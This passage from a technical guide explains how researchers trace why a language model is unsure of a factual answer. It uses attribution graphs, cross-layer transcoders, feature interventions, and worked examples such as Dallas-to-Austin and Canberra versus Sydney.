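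At test time, the method measures how strongly each direction is present in the answer and combines the three numbers with learned weights. It needed 256 labelled examples and no repeated sampling. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 and was the highest of all the methods in four of the nine combinations. On a measure of how much accuracy improves when the model withholds its least certain answers, it came first or tied for first in seven. Its worst result was an AUROC of 0.65 for Mistral 7B on questions about long stories, where the best method scored 0.76. Bakman and colleagues attribute this to stories that were too long for the model to process.

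These results don't test the bound itself, because Bakman and colleagues never measured the ideal strengths βᵢ. They assumed that each was a fixed multiple of the actual strength, and chose the multiples that best predicted whether answers were correct. The method is therefore a classifier with three inputs, which they chose with help from the theory.

Three random directions did worse than the three features for every model and dataset, so the choice of inputs clearly mattered. But how much each feature contributed varied by model and dataset. Comprehension alone did as well as all three features together for Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, and better than all three for Qwen 2.5 7B on another. Context reliance alone did slightly better than all three for Mistral on a third dataset, but worse than chance for Llama on the long stories.

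## Trace why a feature was weak or strong

In the Ottawa example, the "capital city" feature had half its usual strength, which lowered the log-odds by 1.20. The next step is to find out why the feature was weak. The model computed its strength from the prompt and from features in earlier layers, so we can follow the computation backwards.

Circuit tracing shows why a feature was weak or strong by producing an attribution graph for the prompt. The basic technique dates from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) extended it into the version that most later studies follow.

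### How to build an attribution graph

The main obstacle is the feed-forward networks. They are nonlinear, so no fixed number describes how much a feature before the network raises a feature after it. A transcoder gets around this by reproducing the network's output as a sum of sparse features. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the feed-forward networks at that layer and every later one:

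a(k) = σ( W_enc(k) x(k) )

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), for k ≤ ℓ

Here a(k) holds the strengths of the features that read layer k, ŷ(ℓ) is the reconstructed output of the network at layer ℓ, and σ sets any value below a learned threshold to zero.

The transcoder only roughly approximates the networks it replaces. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward networks of a small 18-layer model with the transcoder, then tested the result on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which is the range that matters here. The most probable token matched the original model's only about half the time.

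To study a particular prompt, they therefore make two corrections. First, they add back the difference between each network's real output and the transcoder's version, at every layer and token position. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect later features but have no inputs, so tracing stops there. Second, they freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation at their values from the original run. The attention patterns determine how much each position draws on the others. The rebuilt model then gives exactly the original logits for that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

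With those parts fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear:

edge(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

The weight w(s → t) is how much one unit of the source feature s adds to the input of the target feature t, summed over all direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into the target add up to its total input, which becomes the feature's strength if it passes the threshold. The calculation is the same as for a contribution to the log-odds, except that the target is a feature instead of the two answers.

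Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, rescale each node's inputs to add up to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. The influence of one node on another, along paths of any length, is then:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose a "Canada" feature supplies 40% of the input to a "say Ottawa" feature, which supplies half the input to Ottawa's logit. The path through "say Ottawa" contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to the influence of "Canada" on the logit. If "Canada" also supplies 10% of the logit's input directly, its total influence is 0.30. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the share of the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

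Finally, the researcher groups features that play the same role on this prompt. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model had to complete an acronym, and three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one.

Grouping features by hand is slow, and fully annotating a graph can take an hour or two. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to group the features instead, which cost about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features. The model's groups scored at least as well as human ones on tests of whether a group's description fits its members. But a coherent group can still be uninformative. On addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 group descriptions referred to a step in the arithmetic, and most of the rest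 referred only to digits or other symbols in the prompt.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Its introductory example was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so the model might have worked out the state and then its capital, or memorised a link between the two cities.

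The graph contained evidence of both a two-step route and a direct one. In the two-step route, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" strengthened "say a capital" features, which promote capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" features then strengthened "say Austin" features and also raised Austin's logit directly. The Dallas features also had direct positive connections to the "say Austin" features.

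Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by inhibiting each group of features in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model output other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

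They also traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching group of features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the answer depends on an internal representation of the state, regardless of how much the direct path from Dallas contributes. Swapping in a place that wasn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because the features for such places fit less naturally into this circuit.

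### The same circuit in open models

Claude's weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on it. In May 2025 Anthropic released tools for tracing open models, which it had already used to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the software in *circuit-tracer*, which now also supports Qwen3 4B. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a separate version, and the company Goodfire used its own to study how GPT-2 compares numbers.

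*The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, found that these efforts reproduced many of the original results. The graphs generally made sense, though some pieces were missing and nobody could interpret some parts. The behaviours were often less interesting than Haiku's because the models were much smaller.

The best numbers for capitals come from Patel and colleagues, who gave Gemma 2 2B a hundred prompts like the Dallas one. Half were about US states and half about other countries, such as "The capital of the country containing Toronto is". Their automatic method found a group of features for the unmentioned state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two others the features were present but ungrouped, and in one they were absent from the pruned graph.

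The circuit also appears without a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B using the model's own neurons. From 257 influential neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups that matched Haiku's. Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For example, the model named the capitals of other states when they suppressed "Texas." Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed most answers from the capital to the state.

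This result matters because a transcoder can introduce structure of its own, whereas these neurons are part of the model. But Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand, knowing what Lindsey and colleagues had found. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later automated the grouping and labelling in *ADAG*, tested them on the same circuit in Llama and repeated the analyses on Qwen3 32B.

### Find the weak link in an uncertain answer

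The same kind of graph could show why a model is unsure. Suppose someone asks for the capital of the country containing Toronto, and the model gives Ottawa only 60%. The researcher finds a wording that the model answers confidently, traces both versions and compares the inputs to the "say Ottawa" feature. In these invented figures, four different problems each reduce the feature's strength from 5.0 to 3.0:

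| Input to "say Ottawa" | Confident wording | Country not retrieved | Relation not read | Inhibition | Cause missed by transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canada" | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| "Say a capital" | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| "Largest city" | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Error nodes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| **Strength** | **5.0** | **3.0** | **3.0** | **3.0** | **3.0** |

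If the input from "Canada" has dropped, the model didn't fully retrieve the country, and the researcher should look next at the inputs to "Canada", since the features for Toronto may have responded mainly to its sports teams. If the input from "say a capital" has dropped, the model didn't fully process the request for a capital. A large negative edge means that another feature, in this example one for a country's largest city, suppressed the feature being traced. If only the error nodes have changed, the graph can't explain the weakness.

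The same method works for tracing features that are too strong. If the sound-alike feature gets most of its input from earlier "say Ottawa" features, its label becomes more believable, because the model would be activating names that resemble its own candidate answer. If most of the input comes from a feature for Ontario, the confusion is more likely to be about geography.

The researcher should trace back from the difference between the Ottawa and Oshawa logits. Arora and colleagues used a common setting, tracing from the sum of the five largest logits, but a feature that adds 1 to both the Ottawa and Oshawa logits adds 2 to that sum and nothing to the log-odds. Pruning by absolute values is also common, but a high influence score then doesn't show whether a feature helped Ottawa or hurt it, so the researcher has to check the signs along each path. For the same reason, a group shouldn't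 mix features that push the answer in opposite directions. Arora and colleagues often found that such features responded to similar inputs, and designed their automatic grouping to separate them.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", to which it gave a probability of 65%. Features for "plays" and "sport" raised the logits of basketball, football and other sports. Features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities raised basketball features, which in turn raised basketball's logit and lowered football's. A stronger Jordan signal should therefore widen the gap between basketball and football, while a stronger "sport" signal might do little to change it. This is an inference from the graph, because they were studying how the model recalls facts and didn't try to explain where the other 35% went.

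Patel and colleagues come closer to testing for a weak intermediate step. On their capital questions, doubling the strength of the state or country features tended to raise the probability of the right answer, and suppressing them tended to lower it. Both effects also appeared on questions the model had originally answered wrongly, so stronger features would have helped there. That doesn't prove the features were unusually weak, since doubling a useful feature can help even when its strength is normal. A stricter test would compare the features' strength on questions the model got wrong with their strength on those it got right.

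### What the graph leaves out

Most attempts at tracing don't produce a clear explanation. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error nodes are one reason a trace can be incomplete. On a representative prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt through features, and the rest began at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they could trace only 37%. The problem is worse with unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the model's refusal. *The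 Circuits Research Landscape* also reports that error nodes often block the important paths.

Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with three years to choose from. Their graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but left out the step where the model identified 1945 as the right year. This is inconvenient for studying confidence, because multiple choice is otherwise a good way to fix the form of the answer.

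The gap could also lead a researcher to attribute a weak feature to the wrong cause. Niwa and colleagues found that the relation in a prompt affects which attention heads read the subject. If a model processed "capital" incorrectly, it might therefore retrieve less from "Canada". The graph would show the weak input from "Canada" but not that the relation caused it. In 2026 Neuronpedia added a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that also traces attention.

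Suppression is hard to see because graphs normally include only active features. If the "largest city" feature in the table had contributed −5.0 instead of −2.0, the total input to "say Ottawa" would have been zero, and "say Ottawa" would have disappeared from the graph along with the edge that suppressed it. To get around this, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts and studied features active on at least one of them, which is how they found the circuit behind Haiku's "can't answer" features. This method works if the researcher can guess a suitable comparison. *The Circuits Research Landscape* lists finding important suppressive edges in general as an unsolved problem.

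Even the edges that appear are only predictions about the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one feature and measured the effect on another, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also made the same changes in the rebuilt model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A claim that "Canada" raised "say Ottawa" a few layers later is therefore safer than one about a chain through the whole model.

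### When a transcoder skips a step

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computed them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The network computes:

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network's first layer has four neurons, two for each pair of inputs. One of them computes ReLU(a − b − 1), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, so it outputs 1 if a is +1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. The second layer adds the first layer's four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU again. This gives 2 − 1 = 1 if both pairs differ, and 0 otherwise.

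The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without using any features that read from the second layer. Instead, four first-layer features each responded to one of the four input combinations that make the statement true, and wrote the final answer directly. A graph built from this transcoder would show one step from the inputs to the answer, but the real network takes two steps, since cutting the connection between its layers breaks it. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps.

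Training encourages the shortcut because writing to extra layers adds little to an active feature's sparsity penalty, which depends on the combined length of everything the feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. If four separate features each write one of those vectors, their lengths add up to 4.

The evidence from real models is preliminary. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all the direct support for the top answer to the first two layers, while per-layer transcoders spread it fairly evenly across layers.

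The two versions also differed on how Gemma recites the word "sell" from a standard software licence. The per-layer graph showed general features for present-tense verbs working together with features for words about selling. The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation. Steering against the verb features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model couldn't have memorised. This favours the per-layer account, but nobody knows the true circuit, so the cross-layer account could still be right.

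Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a related problem with capitals. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforcing each other. In the cross-layer graph, the Copenhagen features appeared only in the first layer, and the mutual reinforcement disappeared.

The direct path from Dallas to Austin could be partly an artifact of the cross-layer transcoder used to trace it. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger because the swap with California supported it and the step also appeared in Llama's neurons. In the Toronto example, a cross-layer graph with no "Canada" feature wouldn't show that the model had failed to retrieve the country. Before concluding that the step was missing, the researcher should trace the prompt again with per-layer transcoders or neurons, even though the resulting graph will be larger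 and often less complete.

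## Read off which confusion lowered the confidence

Once a researcher knows which features were weak or strong on a question, and where their strengths came from, the pattern can point to a particular confusion. The table lists six, each with a question that could trigger it and a rewording that should restore the model's confidence:

| Confusion | Right answer and rival | Expected pattern | Rewording |
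|---|---|---|---|
| Names alike | Capital of Canada: Ottawa or Oshawa | "Capital city" weak, similar-name feature strong | Offer Ottawa and Hamilton as the options |
| Best-known city | Capital of Australia: Canberra or Sydney | "Capital city" weak, "largest city" strong | "Which city is the seat of Australia's federal government?" |
| One name, two entities | Capital of Georgia: Tbilisi or Atlanta | Features for the country and the US state both strong | "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" |
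| Right entity, wrong relation | Marie Curie's city of birth: Warsaw or Paris | "Place of birth" weak, "place of work" strong | "Where did Marie Curie's parents live when she was born?" |
| Outdated fact | Men's football world champions: Spain or Argentina | "2026" weak, features for the 2022 tournament strong | "Who won the 2026 men's World Cup?" |
| Prompt against memory | Capital of Poland, after a sentence that says it is London: Warsaw or London | Warsaw features at their usual strength, features that copy "London" strong | Delete the false sentence |

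These patterns are predictions, because most of the evidence that models make such errors comes from their answers, and a wrong answer doesn't by itself show which features caused it. A model might answer Sydney because it barely processed the word "capital", because a feature for largest cities was active, or because Australia alone suggests Sydney. The error fits all three explanations equally well, so the researcher still needs the contributions and the trace for that question.

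### Names that look or sound alike

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model confuses two names that start with the same letters. The prompt describes a successful singer born in New York, and the model has begun the name with "El". It continues with "ton John" when the right answer is "vis Crespo". Adding a sentence about *The Lion King*, a film for which Elton John wrote songs, made his name more likely.

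They explain such errors by associations between words in the prompt and words in the output:

association = log( P(output | words in prompt) / P(output) )

If the associations are independent, they add up, much as features' contributions do. The model gives the wrong answer when the associations supporting it are stronger in total than those supporting the right one.

To find the words responsible for an error, Sun and colleagues made 512 variants of a prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones. They then searched for the combination of words most strongly associated with the wrong output. To test these words, which made up half of the original prompt, they kept them and filled in the rest in four ways. The error came back 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 19.8% for words chosen by the best competing method. In the smaller Olmo-7B, the figures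 were 42.5% and 27.5%. Errors also tended to come back more often when the same words and output appeared together more often in Olmo's training documents, with a correlation of 0.72.

One of the traced errors involves look-alike strings. When asked to summarise a research paper from its web address, GPT-4o instead described a very well-known paper on a training method called Adam. The model mentioned Adam again when given otherwise random text that contained parts of the address.

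This is good evidence that fragments of a name or address can trigger the wrong answer. It is weaker evidence for the Ottawa explanation, because Elton John and the Adam paper are also much more famous than the right answers, and their fame could explain both errors. Models represent how words sound, but these experiments didn't test sound. For the Canada question, the researcher would need a rival answer that is no better known than Oshawa and has a different kind of name.

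### The best-known city instead of the capital

In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2023), Kang and Choi examined whether models prefer words that often appear with the subject of a question. They tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and three smaller GPT-Neo models on facts covering 41 relations. These models were trained on a public collection of text, so Kang and Choi could count the documents that contained both the subject and each possible answer.

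In 38% of GPT-J's errors, its answer appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. For example, it placed the death of Yutaka Abe in Tokyo instead of Kyoto. His name appeared with Tokyo in 43 documents and with Kyoto in 14. (Kang and Choi also illustrate the idea with Toronto as the capital of Canada, but that example is hypothetical.)

The share rose to 95% for facts whose right answer hardly ever appeared with the subject. Part of that rise is expected, because almost any wrong answer would appear with the subject more often than that. Co-occurrence is also often a good guide. Among answers of the right type, the one that appeared most often with the subject was correct about 60% of the time, which was as good as GPT-J when it was limited to the same type.

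A related effect is knowledge overshadowing, where a common part of the prompt outweighs the word that should decide the answer. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) reports that when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, one model answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, because "machine learning" outweighed "African".

They trained models from scratch on synthetic statements to measure the effect. The statements came in pairs of types that had most of their words in common and differed in a few distinguishing words, which determined the answer. One type was up to 100 times as frequent as the other. Their measure of overshadowing compares how often the model gives the popular answer to the two types of prompt:

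R = P(popular answer | rare prompt) / P(popular answer | popular prompt)

It rose with the logarithm of the popularity ratio r:

R = α log( r / r₀ )

where α and r₀ are constants. R rose in the same way with the length of the prompt relative to the distinguishing words, and with the size of the model. The formulas then predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8.0%. All the synthetic statements were true, so a model can make these errors without ever having read a false sentence.

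Prompt length also affects large commercial models. GPT-4o correctly answered that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box had no chance of being alive, but it answered 50% when the word "dead" appeared within a longer description of the experiment.

Zhang and colleagues also have a test for overshadowed words, which is to mask a word and see how much the output changes. On the Australia question, the researcher can mask "capital" and compare Canberra's log-odds over Sydney. In these invented figures, the same wrong preference for Sydney without the word has two different outcomes:

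| Case | With "capital" | Without "capital" | Effect of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Capital" overshadowed | −1.7 | −1.8 | +0.1 |
| "Capital" processed normally | +0.2 | −1.8 | +2.0 |

In the second case, the model gives Canberra 55%, and every feature may be at its usual strength. "Capital city" could be at its usual 4.0 and add 2.0 to the log-odds, while "Australia", at its usual 6.0, has a projection of −0.30 and subtracts 1.8. Confidence is then low because of the projection of "Australia", which favours Sydney whenever the feature is active. Comparing the features with their usual strengths would miss this, because it would attribute no loss of confidence to either one. Co-occurrence bias could well take this form, since it comes from associations that the model learned in training and that affect every question about the country.

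### Two entities with one name

On the question about Georgia, the "capital city" feature doesn't favor Tbilisi over Atlanta, just as it didn't favor Bucharest over Budapest. Confusion over the name would show up as strong features for both the country and the US state, each supporting its own capital. If specifying that Georgia means the country removes the feature for the state and restores the confidence in Tbilisi, the shared name had lowered it.

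The closest example from Zhang and colleagues involves two research papers with "Scaling Laws" in their titles. When asked who wrote the less famous one, DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote the famous one, instead of Yi Tay. The prompt included most of the less famous paper's title, which was enough to tell the two apart. A question about the capital of "Georgia" with no further context doesn't specify which Georgia is meant, so an even split between the two capitals may be sensible.

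### The right entity with the wrong relation

Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and worked in Paris, so the subject-reading attention heads that Chughtai and colleagues found would probably promote both cities. The model then depends on its signal for the relation, such as "was born in", to pick the right one.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model has too little room to keep such facts separate. The researchers trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects, each with 16 relations. In a model that learns these facts well, a subject's vector is roughly the sum of the vectors for its 16 attributes, and the feed-forward network selects the one being asked about. Vectors of 128 numbers were enough for a model to memorise every fact.

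With only 24 to 48 numbers, the attributes overlapped and the models made errors. In 78–84% of these errors, the model named an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, which would happen 0.37% of the time by chance. At 48 numbers, the models split their probability almost evenly between the right attribute and the subject's other attributes. When the model was wrong, the right answer still typically ranked about third out of 4,096.

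This is the clearest evidence that crowded representations make specific, related answers compete. It also connects the kind of error to how the model stores facts. When Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the subjects' vectors at random values, so that the facts had to be stored in the rest of the network, only 39% of errors were of this kind, compared with 84% in a model of similar accuracy with learned vectors. However, the facts were random and the models tiny. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a large model's confusion of one capital with another could have a similar cause, but they leave that for future work.

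Studies of full-sized models link crowding to poor recall, though only by correlation. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked 8,913 of them. They explain recall by a signal and its interference:

reading of concept i = vᵢ · vᵢ + Σ vᵢ · vⱼ, for j ≠ i

The first term is the concept's own signal, which Smith and colleagues assume grows with the concept's frequency in the training data. The sum is interference from every other concept whose direction overlaps with it. This interference should shrink as models get larger. In 16 models from four families, model size and the number of publications on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in reference quality. Smith and colleagues didn't measure the overlaps.

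*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) measures overlap in a study of factual recall across languages. It compares the directions a model uses for an English topic with those it uses for another language. In Japanese, Russian, Korean and Dutch, topics with more overlap tended to have lower accuracy. *Decoding in Geometry* (2026) reports that models reason less successfully when their output probability is concentrated on tokens with similar vectors.

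Crowding can also distort the researcher's feature readings. If the directions for two concepts have a cosine similarity of 0.2, a strength of 5 in one adds 1 to a probe's reading of the other. A moderate reading for "place of work" might therefore come from a strong, unrelated feature. The researcher should check the overlap between the two directions before naming a rival concept.

### Old facts and misleading prompts

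Argentina's men's football team were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model that learned mainly from earlier text may favour Argentina, and if its training data included some reports of the final, the two answers will compete. Asking separately who won in 2022 and in 2026 shows whether it has learned both results. If it has, the problem is that the original question didn't activate the right date strongly enough. Niwa and colleagues' experiments show that dates can change a model's answer. Sun and colleagues list outdated training data among the causes of wrong associations but don't test it separately.

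Researchers have studied conflicts with the prompt much more thoroughly, often using capitals. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) introduced the test in the table, where the prompt contains the statement that London is the capital of Poland, followed by a question about Poland's capital. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the test on 31 models with 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. On average, the models gave the capital they had memorised about 30% of the time.

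Larger models relied more on memory, and 17 of the 31 models relied on it more when the question was about a more frequently mentioned country. But wording could matter far more than either. Qwen3 14B never gave the memorised capital in the standard question format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. So a pattern of features found with one wording may not hold for another, even if the facts and the false statement are the same.

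Fouilhé and colleagues also tested the models without the false statement. All models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got 85% or more of the capitals right, so the false statement did conflict with what they had learned. On questions about who wrote a book, several small models knew none of the answers, so their following the prompt did not indicate a conflict. When Fouilhé and colleagues applied the unembedding to each layer, the preference for one capital over the other became clear only in the second half of the network.

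Earlier studies gave conflicting results about whether a model follows its memory or the prompt when the two conflict. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models kept to their memory 47% of the time in an experiment that only swapped names in a text, but followed the prompt 96% of the time when the prompt contained fluent evidence for the false claim. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

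A probe can help identify the source of an answer. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) built passages that either contained a name or left it out, so that the model had to read it or recall it. Linear classifiers using the models' internal vectors could tell the two cases apart with an F1 score of up to 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall). Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68. On the Poland question, such a probe could show whether London came from the prompt, but not whether the answer was right. Boer and colleagues found that models can still be wrong when they use the intended source.

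### Confident errors and harmless competition

A confident error may show no sign of competition between answers. Suppose a model gives Sydney a 97% probability of being the capital of Australia. The log-odds of Sydney over Canberra, the correct answer, are about 3.5, and the features that should support Canberra are almost inactive. Yet the model is more confused than if it had given Canberra 55%. Sun and colleagues likewise distinguish errors where one wrong association dominates from errors where the associations are nearly equal or all weak.

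*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect confident errors. It treats a model's memory as having limited capacity for telling facts from plausible falsehoods. For facts that follow no pattern, it proves that the best use of this capacity gives some falsehoods high confidence, even if the training data is perfect. On interference in long prompts, *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that models may signal uncertainty when earlier values compete with the latest one, but tend to give a wrong answer with unwarranted confidence when later values have diluted the signal for an early one.

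A hint can show whether the model knows the right answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer. For answers of several tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions. Random, incorrect and generic openings didn't help, so the models already had much of the knowledge they seemed to lack. If a model completes "Can" as "Canberra", it probably has the fact but failed to recall it. But the hint also rules out Sydney, so it can't show whether the signal for Canberra was too weak or the signal for Sydney was too strong.

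A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and see confusion where a question has several acceptable answers. South Africa has three capitals, so a model that gives Pretoria 55% and Cape Town 40% may know the facts. Its "capital city" feature should be strong, and features for both cities should be active, which could easily look like one capital interfering with another. Fouilhé and colleagues removed prompts where the supposedly false capital was also correct. For a single question, the researcher can ask separately for the seat of government and the seat of parliament, and conclude that the model wasn't confused if it answers Pretoria and Cape Town with high confidence.

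### Choose a remedy that fits the confusion

For Georgia and South Africa, the remedy is to clarify the question, because more knowledge wouldn't settle which answer the user wants. Clarification can also help with the wrong relation, and with overshadowing if the new wording gives the deciding word more weight. Zhang and colleagues gave the deciding word more weight during generation by subtracting each token's log-probability with the overshadowed word masked from its log-probability with the full prompt. On a test where a text contradicts what the model has memorised, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 8.5% to 26.8%.

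Looking a fact up is better when the model's knowledge of it is outdated or weak. In Smith and colleagues' study, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 for references on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 publications. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many, to reach 0.90 on the second topic through size alone.

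The form of the retrieved text also affects how much a model relies on it. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-sentence claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models took more of their answers from the prompt, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. The claims in that experiment were false, so a model that looks things up also needs reliable sources. If the confusion came from a false statement in the prompt, the first step is to remove that statement.

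Correcting the training data makes sense when the same association causes errors on many questions, as the one between "Australia" and "Sydney" might. Kang and Choi fine-tuned a model on data that left out the facts whose subject and answer appeared together most often. The model learned more of the rare facts in that data but got no better at rare facts outside it. One possible reason, from Zhang, Li and Wu's *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, is that models fine-tuned on limited text tend to learn which words occur together instead of the fact itself.

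It is therefore safer to add the particular facts the model gets wrong, in varied wording. The overshadowing formula suggests that the first few additions matter most, because halving the popularity ratio always lowers R by the same amount. If the popular statement appears 100 times and the rare one once, one more example of the rare one halves the ratio, whereas halving the ratio takes 25 more examples if the rare one already appears 25 times.

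## Test the explanation by changing the features

Rewording the Canada question changes many features at once, so a wording that restores the model's confidence doesn't prove which feature had lowered it. To test whether the sound-alike feature lowered it, the researcher has to keep the question the same, change that feature inside the model and measure the log-odds again.

### How to run the test

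The researcher should write down the expected results first, including any log-odds that ought to stay the same. In the invented example, the contributions lead to these predictions:

| Change | Ottawa over Oshawa | Ottawa over Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| Sound-alike from 5.0 to 0 | 1.15 | 3.0 |
| "Capital city" from 2.0 to 4.0 | 1.60 | 4.2 |
| Both | 2.35 | 4.2 |

The Toronto column is a control. If suppressing the sound-alike feature also increases Ottawa's lead over Toronto, the feature has a more general effect than its label suggests.

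The first intervention is to suppress the rival feature. If d is the feature's direction, the researcher replaces the internal vector x with:

x′ = x + (new strength − old strength) × d

Suppressing a feature means setting its strength to zero. The other features and the remainder stay the same, and the model continues its computation from the changed vector.

A real test of the explanation suppresses the feature at an earlier layer, so that later layers can respond to the change. Only the normalisation and the unembedding come after the final vector, so suppressing a feature there has to change the log-odds by nearly the predicted amount, whatever the feature does in the rest of the model.

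Next, the researcher raises "capital city" from 2.0 to 4.0 in steps of 0.5. The log-odds should rise to 0.70, 1.00, 1.30 and 1.60. A steady rise is better evidence than a single jump, because a large enough push in Ottawa's direction could force the answer even if the feature doesn't affect the answer to ordinary questions.

For the third intervention, the new strength comes from a matched prompt. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured how much the model preferred "are" to "is". If m is that preference in log-odds, then:

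indirect effect = m(first prompt, with the feature's strength from the second) − m(first prompt)

For the Canada question, the partner could be a clearer wording that the model answers confidently, with its tokens lined up as closely as possible with the original's. The advantage of a swap is that the model itself produced the new feature strength.

Setting a feature to zero has no such advantage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these interventions on one scale. They worked with neurons and similar units, but the formula applies to any single strength:

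λ = 2(c − v) / Δ

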